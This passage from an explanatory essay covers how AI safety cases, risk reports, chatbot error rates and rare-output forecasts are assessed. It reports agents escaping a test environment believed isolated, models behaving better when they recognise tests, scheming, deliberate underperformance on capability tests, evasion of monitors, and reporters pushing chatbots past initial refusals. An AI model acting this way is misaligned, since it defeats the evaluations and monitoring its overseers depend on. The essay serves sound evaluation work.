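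This explains why tests after training are unavoidable, but it doesn't excuse a developer that ignored the hazards earlier. Even a complete record of careful development would leave a large gap in the evidence, because following a development standard gave little indication of a failure rate for conventional software, and language models have no equivalent of the airliner record.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Such effects could arise because a team assigned to write a safety case knows the conclusion before it starts, and a product launch may depend on reaching it.

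Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk. They see Greenblatt's objection as a version of safety engineers' old complaint about "paper safety", documents that merely approve what a company has already decided to do. I find this only partly convincing, since a better definition of a safety case doesn't remove the pressure to finish one before a launch. Outside reviewers who can see the evidence and publish their disagreements would do more to counter that pressure.

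### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI has moved some way towards starting earlier. In September 2026, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI acknowledged that one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants would be hard to make because new abilities keep emerging.

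OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before moving to the next one, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence isn't good enough. A Japanese news site summarises the main protections at each stage (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026):

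| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it in their work | Training to behave as intended, classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public uses it | Training to behave as intended, classifiers, investigation afterwards |

In the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation because it doesn't think training alone can yet be trusted to prevent harm. But a company can believe in good faith that its design isolates a system and be wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's agents got out of a test environment it had thought was isolated.

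OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems and says it can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anyone with access can time this. How much harm the order prevents depends on how soon someone notices that it is needed, which is much harder to measure.

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which estimate the size of each risk instead of arguing for a fixed conclusion. One section of the February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published two versions of its review of this section (METR, 2026). One assessed the text as it stood in April, and the other took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

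METR objected to both the evidence and the argument. It doubted the results of a survey that Anthropic relied on, because it had found in its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. This is an objection to the second premise of the inability argument, because it means the harm may not require the ability Anthropic tested for. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that neither the report nor the review applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

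METR had a better opinion of the evidence in another Anthropic document, about the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the document generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in some places.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best tests and those tests could no longer support an argument that the models lacked the abilities being tested.

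Anthropic also said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This supports METR's earlier objection, because the speedup came before AI could fully automate research.

The reports seem to be more than promotional documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of them but now thinks they reveal a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. He adds that this assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. Outside reviewers with access to the company can partly test that assumption. OpenAI has started a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

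### What a chatbot's error rate measures

Many rates have been measured for general-purpose models, but most are rates of wrong answers or unusual requests rather than harm. In an October sample from the midterm election test, 13.9% of the answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

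The 5.9% is closer to a rate of harm, but it counts potentially misleading answers rather than lost votes. A voter loses their vote only if they ask such a question, believe a wrong answer, act on it and don't find out in time. Suppose a million people ask, and 59,000 get a potentially misleading answer. If 1 in 50 of those people relies on the answer without checking, about 1,200 lose their vote. If 1 in 1,000 does, about 60 lose it. The test provides no evidence about which figure is more accurate.

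The average error rate voters encounter also depends on which chatbots they use. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each of the seven chatbots contributed equally to the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall average of 13.9% applies to a voter only if they pick one of the seven at random.

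The choice of questions matters just as much. The researchers took theirs word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search engine and may differ from what they ask a chatbot. The Washington Post set a harder task, asking six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026) report in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* that the chatbots failed to give an address's congressional district 48% of the time. Both results can be correct because they are rates for different tasks.

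### Which system did the testers test?

NPR reported the results the day before the election, in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of their work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit said it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the exchange.

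Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. People who visit Claude's website use a system made up of the model, Anthropic's default instructions, a web search tool and various filters. A test through the developer interface may include the same model without some of the rest. If so, the measured error rate belongs to a different system from the one most voters used. (It would still be relevant to voters who used another company's app built on that interface.)

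The testers were right to compare the developer interface with the website, but the strength of their evidence depends on how many answers they compared. Suppose Claude's true error rate was 33% through the developer interface and 25% on the website. The testers would need about 500 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 from each, the two could easily look "comparable". Their comparison was internal, so the dispute remains open. Either side could settle it by asking the same questions through both on the same day and publishing all the answers.

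Having a safeguard is also not enough to show that a system is safe. Anthropic had used over 600 prompts to test whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. These rates measure how often the models searched, not whether their answers were right. The Post found that chatbots often repeated mistakes from unreliable websites, some of which appeared to be partly AI-generated.

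Testing the deployed system also requires conversations as long as real ones. NPR reporters posed as voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given at least some of these supposed voters a list of candidates. A test with one question per conversation would have recorded no recommendations.

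OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That objection is fair if the result is treated as a rate, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that ChatGPT never recommends candidates.

Data from real use can show how often people make such requests. In Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 0.01% of those in the US asked for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% contained a request that broke its election rules. If the whole sample was American, 0.002% is five conversations, and the long-run rate could be from about a third of 0.002% to more than twice that figure. Because this is a rate of requests, Anthropic would need to count how many Claude fulfilled, and how many disguised requests its analysis missed, to turn it into a failure rate.

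### Forecasting outputs too rare to see

A developer might test a model on 10,000 questions before releasing it to answer 100 million. If none of the 10,000 answers is dangerous, the rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1 in 3,300 under the $3/p$ rule, which would mean about 30,000 dangerous answers after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) shows how to get more information from the same questions.

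Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so each question has some probability of producing a dangerous answer, even if it didn't in the test. The developer can estimate this probability by asking the same question many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular dangerous text. For most questions it will be practically zero. The developer then examines the few highest probabilities and how the maximum rises as the number of questions grows.

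Let $p_{\max}(n)$ be the probability for the worst of $n$ questions. According to the statistics of extreme values, it should approximately follow a power law:

$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

The developer estimates $C$ and $k$ from the test and extrapolates. In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in a trillion chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The logarithm has halved, from 27.6 to 13.8, so it should halve again each time the number of questions grows a hundredfold:

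| Number of questions | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst question |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a trillion |
| 10,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 million (forecast) | 1 in 32 |

If the developer had asked each of the 10,000 questions once, it would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers. According to the forecast, somebody will probably ask a question after release that produces a dangerous answer about 3% of the time, and would need only a few dozen tries to get one.

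Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of questions, for behaviours such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. The forecasts worked for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the originals, and most were within a factor of ten of the measured value. An error of that size is tolerable when the alternative is an upper limit that could be thousands of times too high, but forecasts this imprecise could not show that a model meets a strict bound by a narrow margin.

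The forecast also assumes that questions after release come from the same mix as those in the test. This may be true of ordinary users over a few weeks, but it isn't true of an attacker who invents a new way to disguise requests, since those requests may be unlike any in the test. The method also needs a definition that a computer can use to identify the dangerous output, which is easier to write for a named chemical than for bad medical advice.

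Importance sampling is another way to estimate the probability of rare outputs. Testers choose inputs that are more likely to cause the output and then correct the estimate for that choice, as the truck's operator did with hard encounters. Wu and Hilton tried this on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), and it gave better estimates than random sampling.

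### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. The truck's detector could not tell the two apart, but a language model may notice that a task looks artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then.

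If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its measured error rate can be misleading. Suppose a model takes forbidden actions in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and takes none in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the real one. If further training makes the model recognise 99% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.01%, and the developer will see a tenfold improvement even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

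OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own, from over 10% of test cases to under 1%. They also found evidence that models misbehaved less when they believed they were in a test, so some of the reduction may reflect better recognition of tests. The real improvement could still be large, but we can't tell how large from the two percentages.

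If a model behaves differently on identical cases when they are in a test, more tests of the same kind will repeat the same error, and reweighting the results won't correct it. The inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, is also vulnerable because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of those abilities.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real material. OpenAI, for example, replays records of its staff's work with Codex, its coding assistant, to see how a new model behaves. This avoids the artificial details of an invented task. But once the new model acts differently from the one in the records, the testers have to simulate the results, and the new model may notice mistakes in the simulation.

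Monitoring real tasks avoids the problem of simulation. OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which its frontier models have access to tools. It could estimate the rate of forbidden actions by dividing the number found by the number of tasks, but the estimate would be too low if the monitor misses some. To estimate how many it misses, the company could plant records of forbidden actions among the records of real use. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 planted records, the real number of forbidden actions is probably about a quarter higher than the number found. This correction is valid only if the planted actions are as hard to spot as the real ones, and a model trying to avoid the monitor would choose actions that are harder to spot.
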